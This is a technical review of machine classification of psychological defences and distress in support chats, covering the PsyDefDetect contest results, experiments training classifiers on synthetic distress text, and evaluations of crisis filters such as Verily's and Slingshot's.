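There is good evidence that language model suggestions influence annotators. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label quotes from community conversations, some with model suggestions and some without. The workers readily took the suggestions, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. Language models also scored significantly higher when graded against the assisted labels. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, though the workers mostly felt more confident. Annotators with a background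 in psychology may be harder to sway than crowdworkers, but defence levels are at least as open to interpretation as the labels in this study.

Na and colleagues cite this experiment and argue that their tool avoids the problem because annotators can inspect its reasoning. As evidence, they report that an expert annotator rejected both recommended levels 24% of the time. This rules out blind acceptance, but it doesn't show how often the annotator would have chosen the accepted levels without the tool.

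Na and colleagues' timing study could have shown how often the suggestions changed a label, because a doctoral student labelled each of 126 messages twice, once with the tool and once without. But they report only the average time saved, which was also 24%. The training rounds are weaker evidence. Kappa fell and rose with the share of suggestions that both annotators liked, as it would if the suggestions were producing the agreement. But there were only four rounds, and the team was improving the handbook and the tool at the same time. The suggestions probably raised kappa somewhat, but the published figures aren't enough to estimate by how much.

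### The contest and the majority class

Teams in the contest trained their programs on 1,864 of the messages and submitted labels for the other 472. According to the *Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026*, 172 participants made 563 submissions, and 21 teams entered the final ranking in April 2026. The organisers ranked the teams by macro-F1 over labels 1 to 8. They left out "No Defense" but kept "Needs More Information" because recognising that there is too little evidence is itself a decision.

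The benchmark uses macro-F1 because one label dominates. High-Adaptive is the correct answer for 243 of the 472 test messages, so a program that always answers "High-Adaptive" has an accuracy of 243 ÷ 472, or 51%. For that label, its precision is 0.515 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.515 ÷ 1.515 = 0.68. F1 is zero for each of the other seven labels, so macro-F1, the average across all eight labels, is 0.68 ÷ 8, or about 0.085.

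The table compares this constant answer with some of the programs. "Zero-shot" means a general language model received instructions but no labelled examples, and "fine-tuned" means researchers trained the model further on the labelled messages.

| Program | Accuracy | Macro-F1 (labels 1–8) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "High-Adaptive" | 51% | 0.085 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 53% | 0.195 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 56% | 0.260 |
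| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, zero-shot | 56% | 0.262 |
| Ministral-8B, fine-tuned | 65% | 0.315 |
| UTS (second place) | 67% | 0.406 |
| Nürnberg NLP (first place) | 70% | 0.420 |

GPT-5 was barely more accurate than giving every message the same label, and Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Next were less accurate than that. Ministral-8B, a far smaller model, did better than GPT-5 after training on the labelled messages. Success therefore seems to depend a good deal on learning how these two annotators applied the scheme, as well as on general language skill.

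DMRS Co-Pilot ran on Gemini 2.5, so its suggestions could have biased the reference labels in Gemini's favour. Gemini clearly beat GPT-5 but only matched DeepSeek-V3.2, so any advantage is probably small.

High-Adaptive messages may be less common outside ESConv. Na and colleagues attribute these messages' 52% share to the natural prevalence of mature defences. But confiding in somebody is itself a High-Adaptive defence under the DMRS, and everyone in ESConv had come to talk. ESConv's creators also favoured chats that went well. A crisis line would probably have a different mix, which would change a classifier's precision for each level.

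The rare labels create the opposite problem, because a few messages can decide the ranking. Only seven test messages are "Needs More Information", and the winner labelled two of them correctly. If it had mislabelled one of those two, its macro-F1 would have fallen to about 0.40, and the UTS team would have won.

The test is also weak evidence of how well the programs would label messages from new seekers. Galat and Rizoiu point out that all 189 chats in the test set also appear in the training set, though with different messages. When they let their system look up examples from the same chat, its accuracy on held-back training data rose from 65% to 97.7%, so they blocked such lookups. No team came close to that figure on the test set, so the overlap probably helped far less there. But every ranked program could have learned from other messages by the people it was tested on.

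### How the leading systems worked

The winning team trained several imperfect models and had them vote, hoping that they would make different mistakes. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP at PsyDefDetect*, describe nine voters in three groups:

- Three versions of Ministral-8B chose from all nine labels and wrote out the answer as text.
- Three further versions of Ministral-8B chose only from labels 1 to 8. A logistic regression made the choice from the model's internal representation of the message.
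- Three versions of Phi-4, a different language model, worked in the same way as the second group.

The versions within a group differed because each had trained on a different four-fifths of the data. If at least two of the first three voters predicted "No Defense", that was the final label. Otherwise all nine voted, and ties were labelled High-Adaptive.

Combining models by vote raised the score considerably. One fine-tuned Ministral-8B scored about 0.31, five versions of it voting together scored 0.373, and the full set of nine models scored 0.420. The voting models had also been trained on 738 dialogues written by GPT-5.2. Another team, VISHC, relied mainly on synthetic text.

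Galat and Rizoiu, who came second, used several Gemini 2.5 agents to generate candidate labels. A separate agent then wrote a case for each candidate and rated the evidence as strong, moderate or weak. Without specific instructions about defences, the system scored 0.268. Adding detailed clinical rules to the prompt raised the score to 0.382, and 16 corrections, based mainly on fine-tuned models, raised it to 0.406.

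Some of the gain from the clinical rules may come from matching the annotators' habits. One of the agents' rules was to prefer the less mature level in doubtful cases, and the annotators' handbook contains nearly the same instruction. Matching the annotators makes sense in a contest, but other raters might resolve doubtful cases differently.

The second-place score is also likely to be somewhat optimistic, because Galat and Rizoiu submitted nine versions, saw a score each time and kept the best. Such tuning easily goes wrong. In their own results, five prompt changes that raised the score on the training data all lowered it on the test.

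### Where the errors fall

The winner's published precision and recall make it possible to work out how many messages it labelled correctly at each level.

| Reference label | Test messages | Labelled correctly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No Defense | 75 | 71 | 0.899 |
| 1 Action | 28 | 14 | 0.583 |
| 2 Major Image-Distorting | 16 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 3 Disavowal | 25 | 8 | 0.291 |
| 4 Minor Image-Distorting | 21 | 7 | 0.350 |
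| 5 Neurotic | 13 | 2 | 0.200 |
| 6 Obsessional | 44 | 22 | 0.436 |
| 7 High-Adaptive | 243 | 200 | 0.833 |
| 8 Needs More Information | 7 | 2 | 0.333 |

Most of the program's 70% accuracy comes from two labels, "No Defense" and High-Adaptive, which account for 271 of its 331 correct answers. It got only 60 of the other 154 messages right.

The winning system labelled 237 messages High-Adaptive, slightly fewer than the annotators did, so it did not over-predict the label overall, although the contest's organisers say all four top systems did. But 37 of those messages belonged in other categories, including 16 obsessional messages and 7 of the 13 neurotic ones. Steigerwald and colleagues consider this the clinically serious direction of error, because a neurotic defence that looks like healthy coping gives nobody a reason to step in.

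Other systems had a stronger tendency to choose High-Adaptive. In Galat and Rizoiu's council, the agent arguing for that level rated its evidence as strong 73% of the time, compared with 32% to 43% for agents arguing for other labels. Of the errors that the council repeated in three separate runs, 54% were incorrect High-Adaptive labels. The council was more likely to mislabel longer messages. Galat and Rizoiu suggest that the model mistakes a detailed account of hardship for mature reflection, when a detailed account without any feeling should indicate level 6.

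Three identical runs of the council gave inconsistent labels for 22% of messages. For the less common labels, between 59% and 80% of the answers that stayed the same in all three runs were wrong, so a service could not treat consistency as a sign of accuracy. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that language models have moderate validity in psychological measurement tasks such as inferring personality, but lists inconsistency over time and sensitivity to the prompt among their main weaknesses.

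The labelling scheme may account for some of the errors. According to the handbook, a pure statement of feeling, such as "I feel sad", is not a defence, but it doesn't fit "No Defense" either, because Na and colleagues define that label as functional, non-emotional talk. An annotator could reasonably label the sentence High-Adaptive self-observation when a program has, just as reasonably, labelled it "No Defense". Gemini 2.5 Pro confused those two labels 64 times, almost a third of all its errors.

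Macro-F1 also gives every confusion between levels equal weight, although the DMRS ranks the levels and a clinician would care how far apart they are. Mistaking level 6 for level 7 counts as much as mistaking level 1 for level 7. Twenty-eight of the winner's 141 errors were swaps between levels 6 and 7.

The winning program's agreement with the reference labels works out at a kappa of about 0.57, compared with 0.639 between the two annotators. The gap between program and people may therefore be smaller than the program's macro-F1 of 0.420 suggests. Na and colleagues do not report the annotators' agreement on each level, so the annotators may have disagreed about many of the neurotic messages too. If so, better models won't raise the score much without better labels.

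### Failure on "Needs More Information"

"Needs More Information" might be the most useful of the nine labels for a working service, because a supporter can act on it by asking another question. But Gemini 2.5 Pro never used the label, fine-tuned Ministral-8B used it 19 times and was right once, and several teams in the contest had an F1 of zero for it.

The instructions probably contributed to Gemini's failure. Na and colleagues prompted the models to answer "No Defense" if the evidence was weak or contradictory, whereas annotators were instructed in the handbook to consider "Needs More Information" in such cases. Gemini answered "No Defense" for four of the seven messages, in line with the prompt.

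The fine-tuned models had a different problem because the training data contained only 28 examples. One team, LinguIUTics, improved its results by adjusting its model's output to make rare labels more likely, but the model then missed more High-Adaptive messages.

The annotators labelled only 35 of 2,336 messages "Needs More Information", and this rarity is a reason for caution. In the other 98.5% of cases, they judged that a single message and the chat before it were enough, whereas clinical raters normally read a whole interview before they describe someone's defences. A more cautious pair of annotators might have used the label far more often, and the programs would then have learned to use it more often too.

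### Newer models and other benchmarks

Galat and Rizoiu also tried two general models from 2026. GPT-5.4 reached a macro-F1 of 0.265 and labelled 30.5% of messages "No Defense", about twice the true share. A council built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.261 and labelled 69.3% of messages "High-Adaptive". GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5 had, but the two tests used different set-ups, and the Claude council did not have the retrieved examples that the Gemini council had. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores don't show what the best current systems can do.

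Other benchmarks label states closer to what people openly write. Verily's crisis filter, for example, made far fewer errors in its tests than the contest winner did. But it only had to distinguish crisis messages from other messages, and many people in crisis say so plainly.

CLPsych, a workshop on language processing and clinical psychology, runs contests that mostly use social media posts. *From Evidence Mining to Meta-Prediction* (Ravenda, Kara-Isitt and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry for the 2025 contest, in which teams worked with timelines of posts. A timeline can show how someone changes over weeks or months, which a single ESConv chat cannot. But a support chat shows how a seeker responds to questions or offers of help, and defences often appear in those responses, so neither kind of benchmark can replace the other.

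### No patients and no outcomes

The decades of clinical research behind the DMRS concern trained raters and whole interviews, so they don't automatically validate labels that two other people gave to single chat messages. To test those labels, researchers could interview a group of seekers, have certified raters score the interviews, and check whether the levels from the chats agree. PsyDefConv has no such interviews. Its seekers were crowdworkers, no clinician assessed them, and nobody recorded what happened to them afterwards. Steigerwald and colleagues add that these workers had agreed to the collection of their chats but not to a psychodynamic analysis of them.

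Some of the findings about seekers are also fragile because the samples are small. Na and colleagues report that seekers who felt shame used more low-level defences. Levels 1 to 4 made up about 31% of their messages, compared with 18% for seekers who chose depression as their emotion. But the shame figure comes from 64 messages in five chats, so one unusual seeker could account for much of the difference.

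The labels may be more useful for describing groups than individuals, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out when averaged. Averaging levels 1 to 7 over the whole test set, roughly as the DMRS does for a transcript, gives 5.77 from the reference labels and 5.86 from the winner's. These averages are close even though the winner got most messages at levels 1 to 6 wrong. But the test set has only two or three messages per chat, too few to show whether the average would be accurate for any one seeker. Even if it were, knowing it might not enable a supporter to help the seeker more.

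## Experiments in training on synthetic distress text

The PsyDefDetect training data contain 48 messages at the neurotic level and 28 in "Needs More Information", too few for a classifier to learn much from. Developers can have a language model write more. Adding synthetic text to real messages can help, but the gains on real text have been small, and some experiments found none. Classifiers trained only on synthetic text mostly did worse on real posts than classifiers trained on real posts of the same kind. The highest scores come from studies that also tested on synthetic text.

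### Why developers synthesise distress text

Researchers usually train on synthetic text to protect privacy, because a message that no patient wrote can in principle be shared freely, unlike a service's transcripts. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) surveys this work and adds 13 case studies. In one, a language model small enough to run on a clinic's own computers generated about 2,800 usable labeled patient messages, so no real message had to leave the clinic.

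How well synthetic text protects privacy depends on the data used to train or prompt the generator. A model prompted with real chats may repeat parts of them, and Apartsin and Aperstein warn that synthetic notes good enough to replace real ones can carry the same privacy risks.

Real collections are also small, and some shrink over time. In *SynSym*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) could collect only 1,717 of the original 3,738 posts in D2S, a set of tweets labelled for depression symptoms, partly because users had deleted posts. The labels can be poor too. The paper cites a check of PRIMATE, a set of Reddit posts labelled by crowdworkers, in which a mental health professional relabelled some posts and agreed with the crowdworkers at a kappa of only 0.09.

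Generating text doesn't fully solve the labelling problem, because a message doesn't always fit the label the developer picked before requesting it. In *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2025) had two expert annotators check posts that GPT-3.5 had written as either suicidal or not suicidal. The annotators changed about 10% of the labels, even with only two to choose from.

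The remaining reason to use synthetic text is that it can cover rare states. Ghanadian and colleagues listed 23 risk factors for suicidal thoughts from the psychology literature and searched for them in three Reddit collections. Their topic-modelling software found no posts about bereavement, dementia, immigration or stigma against sexual minorities, so they had GPT-3.5 write posts on every factor. The software probably exaggerated the gaps, because it also found no posts about anger, which is unlikely in collections totalling about 3,000 posts. Still, a developer can generate examples of a rare problem in an afternoon, while collecting enough real ones might take years.

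### The VISHC pipeline

Vu, Pham and Pham (2026), in *VISHC AT PSYDEFDETECT*, describe a contest entry that tried to fill out the rare defence levels. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote the new messages. The pipeline has five steps:

1. Identify a stressor. The model reads a real seeker message and the chat before it, then names the threat behind the seeker's conflict, such as losing a job.
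2. Prompt with a clinical definition. The prompt gives the stressor and the chat so far, along with the name of a defence mechanism, its definition in the DMRS, a typical pattern and three example messages.
3. Generate. The model writes five messages that the seeker might send next while using that defence. It writes none for High-Adaptive, which already has 968 real examples.
4. Filter. A second classifier labels the new messages in batches. Vu and colleagues keep a batch only if kappa is at least 0.60.
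5. Train. A new classifier learns from the real and synthetic messages together. It combines MentalRoBERTa, a language model trained on mental-health text, with estimated scores for 30 defence mechanisms and simple features such as message length.

The stressor matters because a defence is a response to something. Without a stressor, a model asked for "denial" or "displacement" would tend to write general statements of unhappiness.

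If a batch contained the eight synthetic labels in equal numbers, the filter would be loose enough to accept it even if the second classifier disagreed with the intended label for 35% of messages. Agreement by chance would be 12.5%, so a kappa of 0.60 would correspond to 65% agreement.

### Augmentation dose

Vu and colleagues also varied the dose, the amount of synthetic text in the training data. At ×2, each rare label has twice its original number of messages. The corpus sizes in the table are estimates based on the published class counts and an assumed limit of 500 messages per rare label. Without that limit, the ×10 corpus would have almost 10,000 messages, but the largest corpus Vu and colleagues report has about 5,100.

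| Setting | Training messages (estimate) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama-3-8B, no training | none | 18.0% | 0.086 |
| ×1 | 1,860 | 55.1% | 0.254 |
| ×2 | 2,670 | 55.1% | 0.280 |
| ×5 | 4,070 | 54.9% | 0.278 |
| ×8 | 4,560 | 58.3% | 0.246 |
| ×10 | 4,730 | 52.5% | 0.224 |
| 500 per rare label | 4,970 | 52.8% | 0.263 |

Vu and colleagues officially entered only the ×8 setting, which came 13th. They scored the other settings afterwards on the released test set, so they could identify ×2 as the best setting only by using the test labels.

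The ×8 classifier labelled about 15 more of the 472 test messages correctly than the ×2 classifier did, but it was worse on the rare levels, so its macro-F1 was lower.

The paper's main result is that the official entry beat the prompted Llama model by 40 points of accuracy and 0.16 of macro-F1. How much of this is due to synthetic text depends on what ×1 means. By the paper's definition, each rare class at ×1 is one times its original size, so no synthetic messages have been added. The corpus sizes support this reading, because the smallest corpus has about 1,800 messages, close to the 1,864 real ones, whereas adding one synthetic message for every real one in the rare classes would have made about 2,700.

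Some doubt remains because Vu and colleagues call ×1 an augmentation setting, and because "1×" appears to include synthetic text in another study, *LLMCARE*, which examined cognitive impairment.

If ×1 contains no synthetic text, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.254 by learning from human labels alone. That is slightly better than the official entry, so synthetic text would have contributed nothing to the headline gain. Even for ×2, about 87% of the improvement over the baseline came from replacing a prompted model with a different model trained on the labelled messages. The baseline was also easy to beat, since always answering "High-Adaptive" gets almost the same macro-F1.

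Vu and colleagues credit the quality of their clinical definitions for much of the improvement. They may be partly right, but they did not run the same pipeline with poorer definitions. They compared their pipeline with the baseline, which also used a different model and no training.

The differences between amounts of synthetic text may be mostly chance. The ×8, ×10 and 500-message corpora are nearly the same size, yet their macro-F1 scores range from 0.224 to 0.263, a wider spread than the gain from ×1 to ×2. Vu and colleagues attribute the decline at ×10 to noise from too much synthetic text, but the 500-message setting has slightly more of it and scored higher. Repeated runs would show whether ×2 is really better, but the paper gives only one score for each setting.

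Adding synthetic text also didn't improve classification of the neurotic level, one of the rarest. At ×8, the pipeline increased neurotic messages from 48 to 384, but the classifier still labelled 10 of the 13 neurotic test messages as High-Adaptive. At ×2, it never predicted the neurotic level. In the *Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026*, Ministral-8B, fine-tuned without synthetic text, has a higher macro-F1 than every VISHC setting, though it is a much larger model than MentalRoBERTa. The contest's winners used synthetic dialogues, so the VISHC result doesn't show that such text is useless for this task.

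### Why two models can agree on a wrong label

Suppose the generator has to write a message that shows denial, and produces "I'm in complete denial about losing my job." A second model labels the message Disavowal, the level that includes denial, because it contains the word "denial". The two models agree, so the message counts in favour of its batch. But a person who can say this has noticed their own denial, which is closer to self-observation, a High-Adaptive defence. A classifier trained on many such messages learns to detect words associated with a defence instead of the defence itself.

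Vu and colleagues concede that a message can satisfy both models without serving the psychological purpose of the defence. They say they cannot give an upper limit for how often this happened because no clinician checked a sample.

This validation is circular because one model's output counts as correct when another model, with much the same training, accepts it. The problem is worse when the same model both writes and checks the text. In SynSym, GPT-4o wrote short statements of depressive symptoms and then rated how well each one matched its symptom, and the researchers removed those with low ratings. Without this check, the procedure would have produced 12,650 single-symptom statements. The final dataset has 12,621, so the check removed almost none. GPT-4o's ratings can't show whether nearly all the statements were good or it judged its own work leniently.

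Using a different model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the generator. Apartsin and Aperstein write that a judge with the generator's blind spots may approve its errors.

### SynSym

Unlike the VISHC team, Kang and colleagues had experts check their data. They started with 14 symptoms of depression, such as insomnia and feelings of worthlessness, which GPT-4o broke down into 253 narrower ideas. For each idea, GPT-4o wrote 50 statements, half in clinical language and half in the style of a social media post. It also wrote statements that combined several symptoms, using notes from the clinical literature on which symptoms tend to occur together. The result was 18,254 synthetic expressions.

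Two psychiatrists rated how well each of 300 sampled statements conveyed its intended symptom, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 4.99 and 5.00, which is good evidence that the statements match their labels. But the psychiatrists knew the intended symptom when they rated each statement. Kang and colleagues didn't ask them to label the statements blind or to judge whether a depressed person would write that way.

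A better test of usefulness is whether a classifier trained on the statements can label posts by real people. Kang and colleagues trained MentalBERT, a language model, in three ways and tested it on three sets of real posts. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

| Test posts | Trained on real posts | Trained on synthetic text | Synthetic text, then real posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsySym (Reddit, direct descriptions) | 0.811 | 0.778 | 0.830 |
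| PRIMATE (Reddit, long narratives) | 0.643 | 0.557 | 0.650 |
| D2S (Twitter, often figurative) | 0.603 | 0.518 | 0.614 |

Kang and colleagues call the results from training only on synthetic text "comparable" to those from real posts. That is fair for PsySym, whose symptom list they used to write the synthetic statements, but generous for the other two datasets. The D2S figure is especially inflated because a language model first rewrote the test posts in plainer, more clinical language, and a support service couldn't count on its users to write that way.

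Further training on real posts gave the best score in every row. It improved on real posts alone by 0.019 for PsySym. The improvements for PRIMATE (0.007) and D2S (0.011) were smaller than the variation in those scores between training runs. Kang and colleagues suggest that real posts are necessary partly because each dataset's annotators have their own labelling habits. If so, some of what the classifier learns from real posts is how the annotators label rather than how to recognise depression.

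The case for SynSym is strongest for a service with no labelled data of its own, because classifiers trained on one dataset of real posts did badly on the others. On PsySym, training on synthetic text gave a macro-F1 of 0.778, compared with 0.440 for training on PRIMATE and 0.412 for D2S. The advantage was smaller on PRIMATE, where synthetic text gave 0.557 and the best other real dataset gave 0.510.

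### Tests on synthetic text

Most studies in Apartsin and Aperstein's August 2026 survey do not test on real messages. Of their own 13 case studies, only one reports a score on text written by patients. It classifies medication questions as critical or general, and adding synthetic critical questions raised GPT-4.1's macro-F1 from 0.78 to 0.85. The synthetic questions only supplemented a rare class in a set of 5,000 real questions.

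The case study closest to support chats is a distress classifier for messages from cancer patients. Gemma2-27B wrote 1,273 messages, each with one of three distress levels and one of seven psychosocial responses. The researchers then trained DistilBERT, a small language model, which reached a macro-F1 of 0.864 for distress level on unseen messages that Gemma had also written. No cancer patient wrote any of the messages or reported their own distress, so the score measures how well DistilBERT can recover the distress level given in Gemma's instructions.

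The researchers guarded against label leakage, which occurs when a synthetic message contains clues to its label that a real message would lack. They told Gemma never to name the target label, and two other models then rated the quality of each message. But a message can leak its label without naming it. If Gemma tended to write "I can't breathe" for severe distress and "a bit worried" for mild distress, a classifier could get a high score by learning those phrases.

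The results show some sign of this. A simple model that only weighs which words appear in a message scored 0.805 for distress level, and for the seven responses it beat DistilBERT by 0.856 to 0.834. Subtle distress should be hard to recognise from single words. Real patients may also use these words when they are distressed, but only testing on real messages could show that.

The survey also includes an extreme example of a model recognising its own work. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 3,000 messages from imaginary patients who had recently had a caesarean, at four levels of urgency. It then classified the test messages by urgency, without any training on the task, with a macro-F1 of 0.98. A trained model from another family did almost as well, so self-recognition isn't the whole explanation. The messages may just have been easy to classify, with each urgency level written to be unmistakable.

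Synthetic tests can expose a broken program or help a developer choose between designs before real data are available. In *High-accuracy prediction of mental health scores from English BERT embeddings* (2026), a language model wrote self-reports to match chosen questionnaire scores, and another model learned to recover the scores. The paper states that it uses no real patient text and leaves clinical performance to future work. A reader who saw only "high-accuracy prediction" in the title would probably not expect these limits.

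### Tests on real text

Ghanadian and colleagues used real Reddit posts to test all three kinds of training. The task was to classify whether a person's posts indicated suicidal thoughts.

| Training text | Accuracy on real posts | F1 on real posts |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.91 |

As in SynSym, synthetic text alone gave the worst results and the mixture gave the best. But the real test set had only about 98 entries, so the one-point gain in accuracy is about one entry. The drop from 0.87 to 0.72 is about 15 entries and much harder to attribute to chance. The classifier trained on real posts had an F1 of only 0.70 on synthetic ones, so the two kinds of text evidently differ in ways that affect classification.

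More synthetic text doesn't necessarily help. Arcan and Niland (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection*, tested much larger amounts, adding between 10,000 and a million messages generated by GPT-3.5 to 28,186 short passages from real interviews. The interview participants had also completed a depression questionnaire. F1 was 0.792 without synthetic text and at most 0.790 with any of the 11 mixtures. On a second dataset, made up of stressed and unstressed social media posts, F1 fell from 0.904 to between 0.860 and 0.884.

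The abstract nevertheless highlights the value of synthetic data for improving recall. Recall in the interview data rose in most mixtures, by at most a point, while specificity fell from 0.463 to between 0.364 and 0.424. Both measures are averages weighted by class size, and together they imply that the classifiers became worse at recognising the rarer class, although the synthetic text was meant to correct that kind of imbalance.

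A likely reason is that the real and synthetic messages showed depression in very different ways. Arcan and Niland gave every passage the questionnaire score of the person who spoke it, regardless of topic. One passage with the highest depression rating describes a family meal of Hawaiian food. GPT-3.5, by contrast, was instructed to write messages from someone "likely to be suffering from depression", which invites open statements of sadness. Training on thousands of these messages would do little to help a classifier recognize depression in people talking about everyday things.

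*Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025) also reports that four techniques for adding training text (data augmentation) lowered precision, recall and F1, so the researchers left them out of the final model.

All of these studies used older generators, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3. Current models can probably write more convincing messages, especially if a developer asks for ones that express distress indirectly. It is still unknown whether training on these messages would improve classifiers' performance on real text.

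### Stereotyped distress

A language model generating distress text imitates the typical distressed writing in its training data, within the limits its developers set. Kang and colleagues found that language models often avoided direct statements about suicidal thoughts and used softer phrases about wanting to disappear. To counter this, the researchers required clinical wording in half of the statements. They also excluded metaphor because it made the labels ambiguous. The resulting text contains many clear descriptions of symptoms but few of the indirect remarks that a classifier would most need help with.

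Stereotypes are a particular risk for the groups that synthetic text is supposed to represent better. A prompt about racism or immigration adds the topic to a dataset, but GPT-3.5 still generates the wording, which may not match how people affected by these issues write. Rai and colleagues, for example, found that "I" was a marker of depression in White but not Black participants. If the generator gives everyone the same markers, the dataset will look more diverse, but the classifier will still miss the same people. Ghanadian and colleagues describe their mixed dataset as a step towards fairer detection, but they report no error rates for different groups of real users. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a later study of synthetic posts chosen by topic, also leaves tests across populations to future work.

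Developers can check for both stereotypes and leakage by testing models only on real text. *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes* describes a plan to train the same models on original notes alone, on notes with simple edits and back-translation (translating a text into another language and back), and on notes with large amounts of synthetic text. The researchers used only real records for validation and testing. They chose this design because synthetic notes greatly outnumbered real ones, and the models might have learned the generator's style instead of the patients'.

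A support service would have to run this comparison on its own chats, because the real posts in the SynSym and Ghanadian experiments came from Reddit and Twitter, where people choose what to write about and no supporter asks them questions.

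## Comparisons of synthetic messages with real conversations

A developer whose classifier scores well on synthetic text still has to check whether it works on real messages. The direct way is to run the same classifier on both kinds of text, as Ghanadian and colleagues did with Reddit posts. Few published studies do this with support chats, because few researchers have access to them. Most comparisons instead measure how synthetic conversations differ from human ones, which can suggest where a classifier might fail but not how often.

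### The Verily crisis filter

Nelson and colleagues tested Verily's crisis filter mainly on 1,800 single messages written by language models. The filter, itself a language model with detailed instructions, flags messages that show a crisis, then sorts the crises into eight types, including suicide, self-harm, psychosis, abuse and neglect.

The test was probably much easier than real use. About 91% of the 900 crisis messages state the danger outright. The 900 non-crisis messages are mostly about appointments, insurance, lab results, diet and other health matters, and the list of topics doesn't include ordinary sadness or stress. A support service mainly has to distinguish people in danger from people who are miserable but safe, and the test includes few messages from people who are miserable but safe.

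Two clinicians labelled the 1,800 messages independently, with a kappa of 0.99. Since half of the messages were crises, the clinicians must have disagreed on only about nine. Such close agreement is good evidence that the labels are right, but it also suggests that the messages were easy to classify.

The filter missed nine crises and raised seven false alarms. The paper gives no separate result for the 80 or so crisis messages that were ambiguous. In the worst case, all nine misses were among them, and the filter caught 89% of ambiguous crises. In a service where half of the crisis messages were ambiguous, overall sensitivity would then be about 94%. That would still be good, but a language model wrote these messages, and real people's hints at danger may be harder to catch.

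Nelson and colleagues also tested the filter on 794 mental-health messages from a safety dataset published by NVIDIA and compared it with two general-purpose safety filters.

| Filter | Verily's messages (sensitivity / specificity) | NVIDIA's messages (sensitivity / specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Verily | 0.990 / 0.992 | 0.982 / 0.859 |
| OpenAI Omni Moderation | 0.419 / 0.999 | 0.882 / 0.899 |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | 0.759 / 0.756 | 0.907 / 0.886 |

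Verily's filter had much lower specificity on NVIDIA's messages, probably because the non-crisis messages there were also about mental health, so topic alone no longer distinguished them from crisis messages. The filter's accuracy lead over the next best one shrank from 23 percentage points to about two. NVIDIA's own filter had an advantage on these messages because the company had trained it on some of them.

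OpenAI's filter did far better on NVIDIA's messages than on Verily's, so a synthetic test can make a filter look worse as well as better. OpenAI designed its filter for only some of the eight types of crisis, which partly explains the gap. The filter caught only 10% of the neglect messages, but it also caught only 68% of the suicide messages, a type it is meant to cover.

Even the NVIDIA test may not show how the filter performs on messages from people seeking help. The paper describes the test messages as "human data" but says in its limitations that all messages in the study were simulated. The test also used single messages, and the paper notes that safety filters fail more often in longer conversations.

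Verily funded the study, and eight of the nine authors work for the company and own equity in it. Those eight include both clinicians who labelled Verily's messages. The paper's conclusions are nevertheless fairly cautious. Because crises are rare, Nelson and colleagues expect so many false alarms that they rule out fully autonomous use. They want people to check the alerts and consider validation on patient data essential before any healthcare service deploys the filter.

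### An audit of real chats

Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, has compared written tests with its users' chats. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) gave Ash and several general models four published sets of test prompts. On two of the sets, every model responded safely nearly every time, so those sets could no longer show which systems were better.

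The researchers, four of whom work for Slingshot, then examined 20,000 chats from users who had agreed to share them. A language model, used as a judge, checked each chat four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians reviewed the chats that the judge had flagged but Ash's separate safety classifier had not. They confirmed 80 true cases, although the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them anyway. The judge and the classifier had both flagged another 456 chats. If all 456 were true cases, the classifier caught 85% of the true cases among the chats the judge flagged. The share would be lower if any were false alarms.

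One of the missed chats shows a weakness of single-message tests. A user explained a private set of symbols for different levels of risk, and later used only the symbols. The classifier did not flag them, but the chatbot recognised them from the earlier explanation and gave crisis resources.

The judge itself did well when compared with clinicians, who read 600 randomly chosen chats without seeing its output and found six cases. The judge had flagged all six, along with five other chats, for a specificity of 99.2%. This shows that high specificity is possible on real chats, and it happens to match the Verily filter's figure on synthetic messages. The judge's sensitivity is much less certain, because finding all six cases is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 54% to 100%. At a base rate of 1%, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 random chats to find 100 cases, which helps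 explain why developers test on synthetic messages.

### Ten collections of counselling conversations

In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong and colleagues compared ESConv with nine other collections, seven of them wholly synthetic, to see whether distress rises and falls in the same way. For most of the analysis, they split one of their own collections in two, making eight synthetic collections. They scored distress from 0 to 1 using a language model's emotion labels, but did not test a classifier.

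Three of their measures matter most here:

- *Sentiment change rate* is how often a seeker's sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) changes from one of their messages to the next.
- *Recovery onset* is how far into the chat the seeker first sends a message with a distress score of 0.33 or less. In ESConv, this happens 56% of the way through on average.
- *Coupling* is how much the supporter's turn helps to predict the seeker's next distress level, once the current level is known.

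Coupling is the conditional mutual information I(X; Y′ | Y), measured in bits. X is the supporter's strategy or emotion, Y is the seeker's current distress level (low, medium or high) and Y′ is the next level. Coupling is zero if the supporter's turn doesn't help predict the next distress level once the current level is known.

Suppose supporters use two strategies equally often, and distress falls after half of all their turns. If it falls after 62% of turns using one strategy and 38% of turns using the other, knowing the strategy provides about 0.04 bits of information about whether distress falls. With 54% and 46%, it provides about 0.005 bits.

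A chat can also show coupling simply because both people become more cheerful towards the end. To remove this effect, the researchers shuffled the supporters' turns among moments that had the same current distress level and fell in the same fifth of a chat, then subtracted the coupling that remained.

| Corpus | How it was made | Change rate | Ending positive | Strategy coupling (bits) | Emotion coupling (bits) |
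|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Paid seekers and trained peers | 0.386 | 67% | 0.039 | 0.019 |
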